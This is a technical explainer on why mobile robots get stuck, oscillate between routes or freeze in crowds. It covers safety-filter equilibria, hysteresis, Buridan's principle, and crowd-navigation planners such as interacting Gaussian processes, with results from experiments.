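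Reis and Aguiar later stated the test with this restriction, for a much wider class of systems. An equilibrium on the edge is unstable if the test matrix gives a positive value in at least one direction along the edge, and asymptotically stable if it gives a negative value in all of them. (Their matrix has the opposite sign.) In the example, the test compares how sharply two curves bend where they touch, at the top of the disc. The curve of constant V has a radius of curvature of 0.75 there, and the disc has a radius of 1.5. Because the curve of constant V bends more sharply, a robot that follows the disc's edge moves outside that curve, where V is higher.

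### Why some starting point must fail

Better weights can turn the trap into a saddle, but they can't remove the last stopping point. No other controller whose command depends continuously on the robot's position alone can remove it either, unless it fails in some other way.

To see why, suppose such a controller brings the robot to the goal from every starting point without touching the pillar, and keeps it there. Suppose also that a closed loop of imaginary robots surrounds the pillar, packed so tightly that they form an unbroken line, and that they all start at the same moment, each ignoring the others. Neighbouring robots receive nearly the same command, so the loop may stretch but never tears. No robot may enter the pillar, so the loop can't pass through it. After a long enough time, every robot would be within a few centimetres of the goal, and the loop would lie beside the pillar instead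 of around it. The loop could only get there by tearing or passing through the pillar, so at least one robot on it must never arrive.

Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) invoke this obstruction for an example in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, and cite *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* by Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon (1990). A navigation function is a potential that the designer shapes to fit the obstacles so that its only minimum is the goal. All the other stopping points are then unstable, and the robot reaches the goal from almost every starting point. However, the designer has to know the obstacles in advance.

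Reaching the goal from almost every starting point is usually good enough. A robot gets stuck at a saddle only if it starts on exactly the right line, and any sensor noise moves it off that line. A saddle can still delay the robot, though. For example, take the disc with equal weights and suppose that the desired speed in metres per second equals the distance to the goal in metres. A robot at the top that is one millimetre off centre doubles its offset about every third of a second, and takes about three and a half seconds to move a metre round the disc. A real robot might not move at all at first, because the sideways command close to the saddle may be too weak to overcome friction.

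A designer may therefore settle for one saddle and no traps, and training can sometimes achieve this. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filter around one circular obstacle at first produced a trap that caught paths from a whole region of starting points. After the controller was trained, every simulated path reached the goal. The pattern of the paths suggests a single unstable equilibrium, which is the best possible outcome for a linear nominal controller in this setting.

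Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle (one with a dent or hollow) where a trap exists whichever stabilising nominal controller the designer chooses. Their example concerns linear systems in the plane, so it doesn't rule out a navigation function shaped to the hollow.

The loop argument depends on continuity, so a controller can break the loop by choosing abruptly between left and right and then keeping to that choice. Keeping to a choice is a form of hysteresis, which also helps robots that swing between two options. A memory that changes only gradually does not help, because if all the robots on the loop start with the same memory, neighbours still behave alike and the loop stays whole.

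### Circling and running away

A filtered robot can also keep moving without ever reaching the goal. Mestres and colleagues construct a limit cycle, a closed path that the robot repeats forever. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 in three-dimensional space, centred 2 units from the goal along an axis. The nominal motion moves the robot towards the axis six times as fast as along it, while also turning the robot about the axis. On the far side of the ball, the filtered robot can follow a circle of radius about 0.92, going round once every 6.3 units of time. No choice of α or h removes this circle.

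This limit cycle resembles Speedy's path round the selenium pool, except that Speedy returned to the path after straying and this robot would not. The circle on the ball is the three-dimensional counterpart of the disc's two saddles, with a rotation added. A robot slightly closer to the far pole of the ball slides to a trap at the pole, and one slightly further away slides round the ball towards the goal. The example proves that limit cycles can exist, but a real robot would soon leave this one.

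In the plane, the designer can rule out limit cycles by setting α(h) to a large enough constant times h. Mestres and colleagues prove that every bounded path then ends at the goal or at another equilibrium, for any finite number of separate obstacles.

Some paths don't stay within a bounded area. For example, a cart on a straight track could have an artificial rule that its speed away from the goal, in metres per second, must be at least its distance from the goal in metres, minus one. A cart at rest at the goal obeys the rule, but a cart two metres away must move away at one metre per second or more. Its minimum speed rises as it gets further out, so after three seconds it is at least 21 metres from the goal. No controller that obeys the rule can bring it back.

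A designer would be unlikely to choose that rule on purpose, but Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer independent commands than state variables has some safe region with this effect. The cart is such a system because it has one command (acceleration) and two state variables (position and speed). *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear system with one straight-edged constraint has undesired equilibria, has runaway paths, or always reaches its goal. If the obstacle is bounded, a large enough constant in α keeps every robot that starts in a given area within some larger bounded area.

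### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to shrink the safe region until the nominal controller can keep the robot inside it without the filter's help. The designer allows only states where V is below some level, chosen so that the whole region is clear of obstacles. Mestres and colleagues show that no undesired equilibria then remain. In the disc example, this confines the robot to a narrow ellipse that reaches 1.5 metres north of the goal and about 0.6 metres to either side, so it can't get near the point where it would otherwise get stuck.

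Reis and colleagues instead rotate V about the goal while the robot is moving. Near the obstacle, an extra constraint in their program keeps the slopes of V and h from lining up, and the controller rotates V as far as this requires. In the disc example, a quarter turn would put the heavy weight on the north-south error, and sliding along the edge at the top would then reduce V by 8.5s². The method needs a robot that can push in every direction, a convex h, and a V that isn't perfectly round, since rotating a round V changes nothing. In simulation, every path that had ended at the trap reached the goal.

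The theorem behind this method guarantees that the robot stays safe and that there are no equilibria on the edge, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot arrives. Tan and Dimarogonas object that Reis and colleagues only assume that the enlarged program always has a solution. The loop argument supports the objection. The rotation is a stored value that changes gradually and always starts the same, so at least one robot on any loop round the obstacle must still fail to arrive. If that robot can't stop on the edge, either the program has no solution somewhere, the command jumps, or the robot fails in another way, perhaps by moving forever.

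Tan and Dimarogonas propose a remedy for a different kind of stopping point. When a single program penalizes slow progress instead of requiring progress, the robot can also stop in open space, where the penalty for more effort balances the penalty for slow progress. In one of their examples, the robot drifts away from the goal unless it pushes back. It settles on a circle around the goal with radius √(2/p), where p is the weight on progress, so the radius is half a metre when p = 8. A larger p makes the circle smaller, but no finite p reduces its radius to zero.

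Their modified program starts from a nominal command that already reduces V, and penalises only departures from it. This removes every undesired equilibrium away from the edge, and those on the edge where the command has no immediate effect on h. It needs a valid V, a valid h and a technical condition that keeps the command continuous, which is little more than the original program needed. But it guarantees arrival only from starting points near the goal. In the same example, with a disc of radius 2 centred on (0, 4), the robot can still get stuck at (0, 6) for any value of p. The weights there are equal, so this point is a saddle by the curvature test. In the simulations, only one path ends at it.

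With several obstacles, a V that suits one may cause a trap at another. Reis and Aguiar call V compatible with an obstacle if, with only that obstacle present, the goal is the only stable equilibrium. For each obstacle, they compute the compatible V closest to the designer's original. When the robot enters a region where an obstacle's constraint conflicts with progress, the controller gradually reshapes V into the version compatible with that obstacle, then restores the original. In a simulation with three elliptical obstacles, the original V was compatible with two and produced a trap at the third. With reshaping, the robot reached the goal from every starting point they tried.

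The method works for linear systems and for systems that can move in every direction and stay still without a command. It requires a quadratic V and elliptical obstacles with separate unsafe regions. Designers can merge overlapping obstacles into one larger shape, but that shape may not be an ellipse. Reis and Aguiar say their method doesn't exclude limit cycles, and they prove that in general no choice of V removes every equilibrium on the edge.

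A cruder remedy, from work on teams of robots, adds a steady disturbance to the constraints to free a stuck robot. It has been criticized because it changes the safety condition itself, so a robot on the edge of the safe region may leave it. This matters because, with a plain safety filter, a robot gets stuck only on that edge.

A higher-level planner can avoid the problem by giving the nominal controller a temporary goal to one side of the obstacle, so that the desired motion no longer points straight at it. The planner then has to choose a side, and it may later switch to the other.

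## Why do robots swing between two options?

A planner may send a robot left around a pillar, then switch to the right a tenth of a second later. If the planner keeps switching, the robot drives toward the pillar, which lies between the two routes. This switching has several causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Steering that lags behind the forces

When a robot using a potential field drives down the middle of a corridor, the two walls push it equally hard. If it drifts left, the left wall pushes harder and the robot steers back to the right. But steering takes time, and a robot that responds late is still turning right when it gets back to the middle. It overshoots, then responds late to the right wall as well.

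Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, studied this on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Its software divided the surroundings into 10-centimetre cells. Each occupied cell repelled the robot with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and the target attracted it with a constant force. The researchers switched off the distance sensors and entered the obstacles by hand, so noisy readings can't explain the robot's behaviour.

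Let θ be the robot's heading, measured from the line of the corridor, and δ the direction of the combined force. The controller commands a turning rate of k(δ − θ), and the steering motor approaches that rate with a time constant τ:

τθ″ + θ′ + kθ = kδ.

The walls enter through δ. Each metre of sideways drift turns δ back by N radians, and a robot with speed V and a small heading θ drifts sideways at about Vθ. So δ′ is −NVθ, if the direction of the target hardly changes. Differentiating the first equation and substituting gives

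τθ‴ + θ″ + kθ′ + kNVθ = 0.

The computer adds a delay T between measurement and command. For short delays, a standard stability test shows that the swings die out only if

NV(τ + T) < 1.

Here V(τ + T) is roughly how far the robot travels before it has responded, and 1/N is the sideways drift that would turn the commanded direction by one radian. The first distance must be shorter than the second.

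In a corridor, this condition becomes L³ > 4W²V(τ + T)f, where L is the distance from the middle to each wall, W is the robot's width and f is the strength of repulsion relative to attraction. CARMEL had τ = 0.3 seconds, T = 0.065 seconds and f = 0.8. If W is the 0.8-metre diameter of CARMEL's sensor ring, the corridor must be at least about 1.7 metres wide at full speed, or 1.3 metres at half speed. In the experiment, one wall jutted into the passage after four metres. CARMEL adjusted smoothly in a wide corridor, but in a narrow one it began to swing and eventually collided.

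With weaker repulsion, CARMEL would have driven more steadily down corridors, but Koren and Borenstein chose f = 0.8 because it was just enough for the robot to avoid a small obstacle directly ahead at full speed.

Koren and Borenstein considered four drawbacks inherent to potential fields. Robots swing in narrow passages, and they also swing beside a single obstacle, as the robot CARMEL did when it passed a break in a wall. They get trapped in dead ends. They may also turn away from a doorway, because the combined push of the two door posts points away from the gap. A planner with a wider view could get a robot out of traps. The swings were harder to notice, because simulations often left out the robot's reaction time and slow robots didn't show the problem. Koren and Borenstein abandoned potential fields for their own method, the vector field histogram, which gave smooth motion on the same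 hardware with the same sampling time.

### Replanning near a tie

A robot may also swing between two options even when its steering responds perfectly. Most planners recompute the route several times a second from fresh measurements, and if two routes differ by less than the measurement noise, their ranking can reverse from one cycle to the next. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls this "action flip-flop" and traces it to near ties combined with frequent replanning and no commitment to the chosen plan. Each plan may be sensible, but the robot never follows one long enough to make progress.

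Some planners switch between two routes without comparing them. A common type starts with a rough guess of the path and refines it, which changes the path's shape but rarely moves it to the other side of an obstacle. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* that the initial guess therefore implicitly determines which side the robot takes, and that inconsistent guesses make the robot indecisive. In *SanD-Planner* (2026), a planner without access to its previous plan alternated between the two sides of an obstacle until it collided.

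Replanning faster can make matters worse. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues (2007), in *Hybrid MPC*, consider a robot that moves at most a distance s per cycle and chooses to go left or right based only on its measured position. A line divides the positions where it would choose left from those where it would choose right. Suppose the robot is on the left, less than s from the line, and a measurement error smaller than s makes it appear to be on the right. It then takes the step that suits its apparent position. If this step crosses the line, the robot ends up within s of it, because the step is no longer than s. If the step doesn't cross, the robot is still within s of the line, because the same step from the apparent position, less than s away, would have ended on the right. Certain sequences of small errors can therefore keep the robot near the line indefinitely or make it crash.

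At 1 metre per second with ten plans a second, these errors may have to be nearly 10 centimetres. With a hundred plans a second, errors below 1 centimetre are enough. This is a worst case, since random errors are unlikely to push the wrong way every time. Shortening the delay helps with late steering, but a designer who speeds up the control loop to stop a robot weaving down corridors may make it more vulnerable to these errors in front of a pillar.

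### Chattering at a threshold

Chattering is rapid switching at the threshold of a rule, and it can happen without noise or a near tie between routes. Suppose a robot drives towards its goal at 0.5 metres per second while the nearest obstacle is more than a metre away, and backs off at the same speed when the obstacle is closer. At the one-metre threshold, each movement takes the robot across the line and triggers the opposite movement. With 20 control cycles a second (all these numbers are illustrative), the robot repeatedly moves 2.5 centimetres forward and 2.5 centimetres back.

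Noise makes the problem with thresholds worse. The vector field histogram, which replaced CARMEL's potential field, labels each direction open or blocked by comparing its obstacle density with a fixed threshold. In *VFH+*, Ulrich and Borenstein (1998) report that a narrow opening could switch back and forth between the two labels within a few cycles. The robot's heading then alternated between this opening and another, which could bring the robot very close to an obstacle.

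One remedy is hysteresis, which means keeping the current choice until a rival is better by a set margin. It can be implemented with two thresholds for obstacle density. A direction becomes blocked only when the density rises above the higher threshold, and becomes open only when it falls below the lower one. Otherwise, the direction keeps its current label.

If the robot that backs off used hysteresis, retreating to 1.2 metres before advancing again, each round trip would take 0.8 seconds instead of 0.1, but the robot still wouldn't reach its goal. The avoidance rule also has to take it round the obstacle. In *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, Berkane and Bisoffi (2019) combine an avoidance mode and a goal-seeking mode, with a band of hysteresis between them. They prove that the vehicle avoids a spherical obstacle and reaches its goal without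 chattering.

### Buridan's Principle

Lamport (2012) argues in *Buridan's Principle*, which he first wrote in 1984, that no physical mechanism can guarantee that a robot will commit to one option by a deadline. The name comes from the tale of an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

The bales are at 0 and 1, and A(x) is the ass's position after some fixed time if it starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the starting point make only tiny changes in the result, it can't jump from 0 to 1, so some range of starting points must leave the ass between the bales. This holds for any length of time, including one long enough for the ass to starve. Lamport's general principle is that a discrete decision based on a continuous range of inputs cannot be made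 within a bounded time.

Adding a tie-breaking rule, the usual suggestion, doesn't remove the difficulty, because the robot must still decide whether the options are tied. Suppose it goes left whenever two routes differ by less than a second. It then goes right only if the right-hand route is at least a second faster, so the difficulty has moved from a difference of zero to a difference of one second. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport finds a similar flaw in a newspaper proposal to settle very close elections by tossing a coin, since somebody would still have to decide whether the count was close enough for the coin.

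A simple model shows how much this matters. Let x be the robot's offset from a tie, with −1 meaning fully committed to the left and 1 to the right. Near a tie the push to either side is usually weak and grows with the offset, so let x′ = x per second. A robot that starts at x₀ has an offset of x₀eᵗ after t seconds. It is still undecided after T seconds only if |x₀| is below e^(−T). If the starting offset is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance of this is

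P(undecided after T seconds) = e^(−T).

The average decision takes one second, and the chance that a decision is still unmade is 0.7% after 5 seconds and about 45 in a million after 10. Waiting a little longer greatly reduces this chance, but no finite wait brings it to zero.

The argument depends on continuity, and engineers long resisted it on this point. A flip-flop, the circuit that stores a single bit, has only two stable states, so its behaviour seemed discontinuous. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport and Palais (1976) argued that this behaviour is continuous in a suitable mathematical sense. While switching between states, the circuit can linger at an intermediate voltage that some parts of the computer read as 0 and others as 1. Designers now allow the circuit enough time to settle that the chance of this is negligible.

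Robots benefit from that precaution. A planner that compares two stored numbers will almost always answer on time. Buridan's Principle is therefore a poor explanation for most plan flipping, where the planner decides promptly and then reverses itself. The principle matters more for a robot whose motion responds smoothly to its position, like the one in the model.

Randomness has also been proposed as a way out of indecision, because small vibrations would topple a ball balanced on a knife edge. Lamport replies that random vibrations are as likely to hold up a falling ball as to topple a balanced one. They prevent anyone from deliberately arranging a long indecision, but they don't prevent an accidental one. The model supports his argument. Suppose random pushes alone would typically move the robot by 0.01 in one second. Without them, a robot that starts exactly at the tie would stay there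 forever, but with them it has only about a 0.5% chance of still being undecided after ten seconds. For a random start, the chance remains almost exactly e^(−T), because the pushes send about as many robots towards the tie as away from it.

Lamport found that even a quantum measurement, which seems to offer truly discrete outcomes, can fail to give one within a limited time. In a device that reads an electron's spin as up or down, a time limit leaves some chance that the electron misses both detectors. In 1984 he had no general proof that quantum mechanics obeys the principle, though he later thought newer theories of measurement might supply one. Experiments can't prove continuity either, because their precision is finite. Engineers can still learn from the principle that a decision may occasionally take far longer than expected.

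Another option is to remove the deadline. Lamport describes a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver must keep up speed, the car will hit the tree on some approaches. If the driver slows down as the choice becomes more doubtful, the car stops in time, and the worst outcome is a long wait in front of the tree. Slowing down sacrifices liveness for safety, which is usually worthwhile.

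### What it costs to keep a choice

With hysteresis, a robot switches from left to right at one threshold and back at another. Ties can still occur at each threshold, but the two are far enough apart that noise seldom carries the robot across both. The designer has to decide how wide to make the gap.

Suppose a robot replans ten times a second and is choosing between two routes that take equally long. Its estimate of the difference in travel time has an error with a standard deviation of one second, independent from cycle to cycle. A queue then forms on the current route, adding 0.2 seconds to its travel time every second. These numbers are illustrative, and the last column assumes error-free estimates.

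| Margin | Average time between reversals at a tie | Delay before leaving the worsening route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 seconds | None |
| 1 second | 0.6 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 74 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 53 minutes | 20 seconds |

A margin of four times the noise practically stops the flipping, but the robot may stay in the queue for 20 seconds after the other route has become better. Noise usually shortens the wait, because one large error in the right direction can trigger the change. With the four-second margin, half of the robots would leave within about 11 seconds. If the route became three seconds slower and stayed that way, a robot with exact estimates would never leave it. *The Irrational Machine* treats this loss as a tradeoff for commitment and limits it to a small tolerance set by the designer.

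Many planners express the margin as a proportion. *SHINE* (2024), a method for navigating crowds, multiplies the estimated cost of staying on the current side by a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.8, for example, the robot switches only if the other side's estimated cost is more than 20% lower. A proportional margin shrinks with the costs, from 10 seconds on a 50-second route to 0.4 seconds on a 2-second route. If the noise doesn't shrink too, the robot can start flipping again as it nears the goal.

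VFH+ instead penalizes turning. Each direction's penalty is 5 times its angle from the target, plus 2 times its angle from the robot's current heading, plus 2 times its angle from the last chosen direction. The robot picks the direction with the lowest penalty. Suppose the target is straight ahead and the robot has chosen an opening 45° to the left. Before it starts to turn, it will switch to an opening on the right if that opening is less than 25° from the target. Once it faces left, the opening on the right must be less than 5° from the target, so the robot becomes more committed to its choice as it turns. Ulrich and Borenstein require the first weight to exceed the sum of the other two. With weights of 4, 2 and 2, a robot facing left would not turn back even for an opening directly toward the target. They also warn that without any commitment, a robot can hesitate between left and right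 until it bumps into a single obstacle in its path.

A minimum time between switches is simpler because it needs no estimate of the noise. But a robot moving at 1 metre per second that must keep its choice for two seconds travels two metres before it can correct a mistake. If a person steps into its path during that time, the hard constraint on distance has to override the plan, and the robot may stand still until the timer allows it to try the other side.

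The Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of open-source robot software, includes a planner called *teb local planner* that offers both a margin and a timer. Both are off by default, according to its documentation. According to ROS's *Changelog for package teb_local_planner* (2018), the timer might reduce oscillations in some scenarios, but it is left off to avoid changing how existing robots behave. The documentation still lists noise-driven oscillation among the problems to be solved.

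A planner can also commit to a side and keep checking the alternatives. De Groot and colleagues' planner optimises several paths in parallel, each constrained to pass the pedestrians in a different way. It can then score the paths fairly against each other and identify which one continues the previous plan. *Not All History Helps* (2026) presents a planner for driverless cars that is intended to commit more selectively. It draws on its previous plan while that plan still suits the traffic, and adjusts the plan's influence when the car has to speed up or slow down.

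### Controllers that remember a side

In theory, a controller that chooses abruptly between left and right avoids the limit on continuous controllers, but real measurements contain errors. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues (2006), in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, prove that arbitrarily small errors can keep any memoryless controller, even an abrupt one, close to the line between left and right. This is the earlier argument about steps and errors, applied as the steps shrink to zero.

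One remedy is a hybrid controller, which combines continuous motion with a stored setting that changes in jumps. In one example, a robot arm must deliver objects to either of two places, at −1 and 1 on a line, and the stored setting records its current destination. The arm may switch only when its squared distance from that destination is at least 1.3 times its squared distance from the other, and it must switch by the time the ratio reaches 2. Just after a switch, only a measurement error of about 0.12 or more could send the arm back. Without the stored setting, any error, however small, could send it back near the midpoint.

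To steer a vehicle around an obstacle, Sanfelice and colleagues give the controller two potentials. One leads the vehicle past one side of the obstacle and blocks the other side, and the second does the reverse. Neither has a saddle in front of the obstacle. The controller follows one potential until its value exceeds the other's by a set ratio. In a simulation with an ordinary potential field, measurement errors chosen to trap the vehicle steered it to the saddle and held it there. With the hybrid controller, errors of 0.08, more than twice the obstacle's radius, pushed one vehicle off its first route, but the controller switched sides once and brought it to the target.

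*Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (Murillo-González and Poveda, 2022) extends the method to vehicles that estimate their position from camera images. A neural network's position estimate always contains some error, so a smooth controller has no guaranteed margin near the dividing line, however well the network is trained. The paper's hybrid controller also kept working in simulation when sensors failed or cameras were partly covered. Its guarantee assumes that the obstacle fits inside a circle of known position, well away from the target, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks across the chosen side.

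## Why does a robot in a crowd decide that no path is safe?

A robot in a crowd has to plan around where people will be as well as where they are. If its forecast leaves no free space, standing still may be the only plan that keeps the required distance from everyone. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this as the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres even though a way through usually exists.

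### Forecasts that fill the gap

Many planners forecast each pedestrian separately. A standard tool is the Kalman filter, which can model a person as roughly keeping their current velocity, with some random variation added at every step. Each new measurement reduces the uncertainty, but there are no measurements of the future, so the uncertainty grows the further ahead the planner forecasts.

Suppose two people stand 4 metres apart and a robot needs to pass between them. In this illustrative example, the planner's uncertainty about each person's position along the line between them has a standard deviation of 0.3 + 0.5t metres, t seconds ahead. The planner keeps the robot at least two standard deviations, or 0.6 + t metres, from each person's expected position. The two forbidden zones meet when

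2(0.6 + t) = 4,

which gives t = 1.4 seconds. From then on, the planner treats the gap as closed. A robot half a metre wide runs out of room even sooner, after 1.15 seconds, so at 1 metre per second it can't plan to pass through a gap more than about 1.2 metres away. Stopping for another look doesn't help, because the new forecast spreads just as fast as the old one.

Meanwhile, the two people may not have moved at all. Under the model, the chance that either has reached the midpoint is only about 4.5% even at 1.4 seconds. A planner that accepted more risk would go through, but the chance rises to about 42% at five seconds, so a looser risk limit helps only when the gap is fairly close.

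Some researchers therefore tried to limit the uncertainty. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a method that keeps the uncertainty at the level of the measurement noise, because the robot will have replanned with newer data before it reaches the gap. In the example, the standard deviation would stay at 0.3 metres and leave 2.8 metres of free space. Other groups built more accurate models of how individual people walk.

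### Why a perfect forecast can still leave no path

Trautman argues that neither approach cures freezing in a dense crowd. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that several people walk towards the robot side by side, with 0.8 metres between neighbours. The robot is half a metre wide and must keep 0.3 metres clear on each side, so it needs 1.1 metres. Even if it knew exactly where everyone was going, it would find no gap wide enough. Yet two neighbours could let it through by each moving 15 centimetres aside.

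The general argument compares the robot with one that knows the future. Let J be the cost of a robot path, including its length and the danger of collision, and let z stand for everything the robot will observe up to the end of the trip. The expected cost of the best possible plan is at least

E[min J(robot path, given z)].

This is the average cost for a robot that sees the whole future before choosing its path. A real robot has to choose with less information, so on average it can't do better. Trautman and Patel point out in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that this lower bound can be prohibitively high in a dense crowd, in which case better forecasting can't bring the cost down to an acceptable level.

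The argument assumes that people's paths don't depend on what the robot does, the assumption that Sinhmar and colleagues criticised. It therefore shows only that prediction doesn't help when it ignores the robot's effect on people. A robot that forecast how people would respond to each of its possible paths could find the missing gap. People get through crowds by adjusting to one another, and Trautman concludes that the robot's model has to include this.

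### Predicting the robot along with the people

Trautman and Krause's remedy, interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, which here describes how one person or the robot tends to move. The method multiplies these separate distributions together and adds a term that makes close encounters unlikely:

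p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f₁ | z₁) ⋯ p(fₙ | zₙ).

Here f_R is the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ are the people's paths, each z is what the robot has measured so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The interaction term ψ is a product over every pair of agents and every time step. Each factor is

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two agents at that time, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. A factor is close to 1 when the agents are far apart and falls to 1 − α if they coincide.

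The planner finds the most probable combination of paths for the robot and the people around it, and the robot takes the first step of its path. It then measures everyone's position again and repeats the calculation.

A simplified illustration shows how this can open a gap. Two people are walking towards the robot, and each will keep straight on with probability 0.7 or step aside with probability 0.3. Considered alone, the robot would go straight with probability 0.9 and take a long detour with probability 0.1. Let ψ be 1 if the robot detours or both people step aside, 0.1 if it goes straight and only one steps aside, and 0.01 if it goes straight and neither does. The leading combinations then have these weights:

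- The robot goes straight and both people step aside: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.081.
- The robot detours and both people keep straight on: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.049.

The robot goes straight. A planner that forecast the people separately would give them only a 9% chance of both stepping aside, so it would take the detour. If the detour were short, so that the robot's probabilities were 0.6 for going straight and 0.4 for the detour, the weights would be 0.054 and 0.196, and the robot would take the detour. The joint model can therefore assign the avoiding to whoever can do it more easily.

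The prediction can also be wrong. In the first case, the model gives about a 66% chance that both people will step aside if the robot goes straight, so the robot has to be ready to stop or replan. The method assumes that its prediction correctly describes how people behave, but its developers acknowledge that this is presumably untrue.

### The cafeteria experiments

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Signs warned customers about the filming and the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planners received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. When the crowd was denser than 0.3 people per square metre,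 customers hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the team added camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

In about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and completed 488, at densities of up to about one person per square metre. They tested two versions of interacting Gaussian processes. The basic version gives each person a single destination, while the extended one allows several possible destinations, such as the food counters, and uncertain arrival times. They also tested a noncooperative planner, which used several destinations but had no interaction term, and a reactive planner, which could only drive straight towards the goal at whatever speed was safe. Six people drove the robot by remote control in 85 runs.

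An operator stayed near the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The team counted these runs as unsafe, so the rates below are for emergency stops, not collisions.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Interacting, one destination | 89 | 28% | About 42% |
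| Interacting, several destinations | 108 | 19% | About 32% |

In the raw figures, the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the extended interacting planner, but the planners didn't face equally dense crowds. Judging from the published counts, 32 of the basic interacting planner's 89 runs were at the lowest densities, where neither it nor the noncooperative planner had an unsafe run. Only 11 of the noncooperative planner's 126 runs were at those densities. The last column estimates how each planner would have done with the noncooperative planner's mix of densities, which reduces the threefold difference to about twofold. These estimates are rough because some density bands contain only a handful of runs.

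The basic interacting planner still did better than the noncooperative one, even though it had a cruder model of where each person was going. This supports Trautman's claim that modelling the interaction matters more than improving individual forecasts. The noncooperative planner often made the robot creep along the walls to avoid the crowd, and many of those runs failed because the robot couldn't steer precisely enough.

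Trautman and colleagues also say that the extended planner performed comparably with the human drivers at close to one person per square metre, which is fair for travel time but not for safety. Travel times were similar at most densities, but all five of the planner's runs in the two densest bands ended in an emergency stop, while the human drivers never needed one. The reactive planner was also always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

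### Frozone and learned policies

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) aims to prevent freezing without relying on anyone's cooperation. The robot uses a depth camera to find pedestrians likely to get in its way, and predicts where they will be a short time later. The smallest convex shape that contains all the predicted positions is called the potential freezing zone. If the robot is heading into the zone and is too close to a pedestrian, it turns away by a limited angle, passing behind people when it can. When there is more than one person per square metre, a learned collision-avoidance policy takes over.

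In one simulated test, a single pedestrian started 3 metres away, walked straight towards the robot and stopped in front of it. Three other methods got stuck or oscillated for more than ten seconds in every trial, while Frozone never did. In simulated scenes with 5 to 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in 60% to 80% of trials. The researchers also tried it on two real robots but described the results only in general terms. They noted that real people made the task easier by helping to avoid the robot.

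Sathyamoorthy and colleagues claim that a robot can avoid freezing without human cooperation at densities of up to one person per square metre. In the cafeteria, the noncooperative planner was unsafe in more than half of its runs at only 0.3 people per square metre. The two planners differ too much for either result to refute the other, but Frozone's failure rate of 20% to 40% suggests that the claim is optimistic.

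Other researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, used a learned policy that accounts for coordination between the robot and people. However, a large penalty for collisions can teach a robot to stand still. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, add a penalty for coming close to people, but reduce its weight as the crowd around the robot gets denser.

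In a simulated arena of 3 by 3 metres with 21 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 86% of trials, compared with 80% when the penalty kept its full weight. ORCA, a geometric method in which agents share the work of avoiding each other, succeeded in 75% of trials, even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity. ORCA also froze more as the crowd grew denser, while the robot using the learned policy stood still less than 1% of the time.

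### Recent trials among real people

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the robot follow people who are going its way. A learned policy chooses a point that would bring the robot into line with a suitable group, and a second planner steers towards this point while keeping away from people. In one simulated scene, the straight route looked clear but led into a stream of oncoming pedestrians beyond the robot's sensing range. Two planners without the learned policy drove into the stream and froze, while HiCrowd joined people heading in the robot's direction and arrived first.

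The team then ran 20 trials in a crowded science museum during a holiday, often with about ten people around the robot. They observed no freezing and no collisions. They also used the robot at Expo 2025 in Osaka, but don't say how many trials they ran there.

Twenty trials without a failure are encouraging, but a robot that froze in 14% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of completing all twenty without freezing. The experiment was permitted only if a supervisor held the robot's handle whenever it moved, so visitors may have made room for the supervisor as much as for the robot. The team tried no other planner in the museum, so we don't know whether a simpler one would have frozen there.

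*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) reports similar results for a method based on game theory. A four-legged robot using the method completed ten runs among 4 to 10 people without freezing or colliding. The researchers say they meant these runs to show that the method is practical, not to compare its performance with that of other methods.

### Robots that count on people to move

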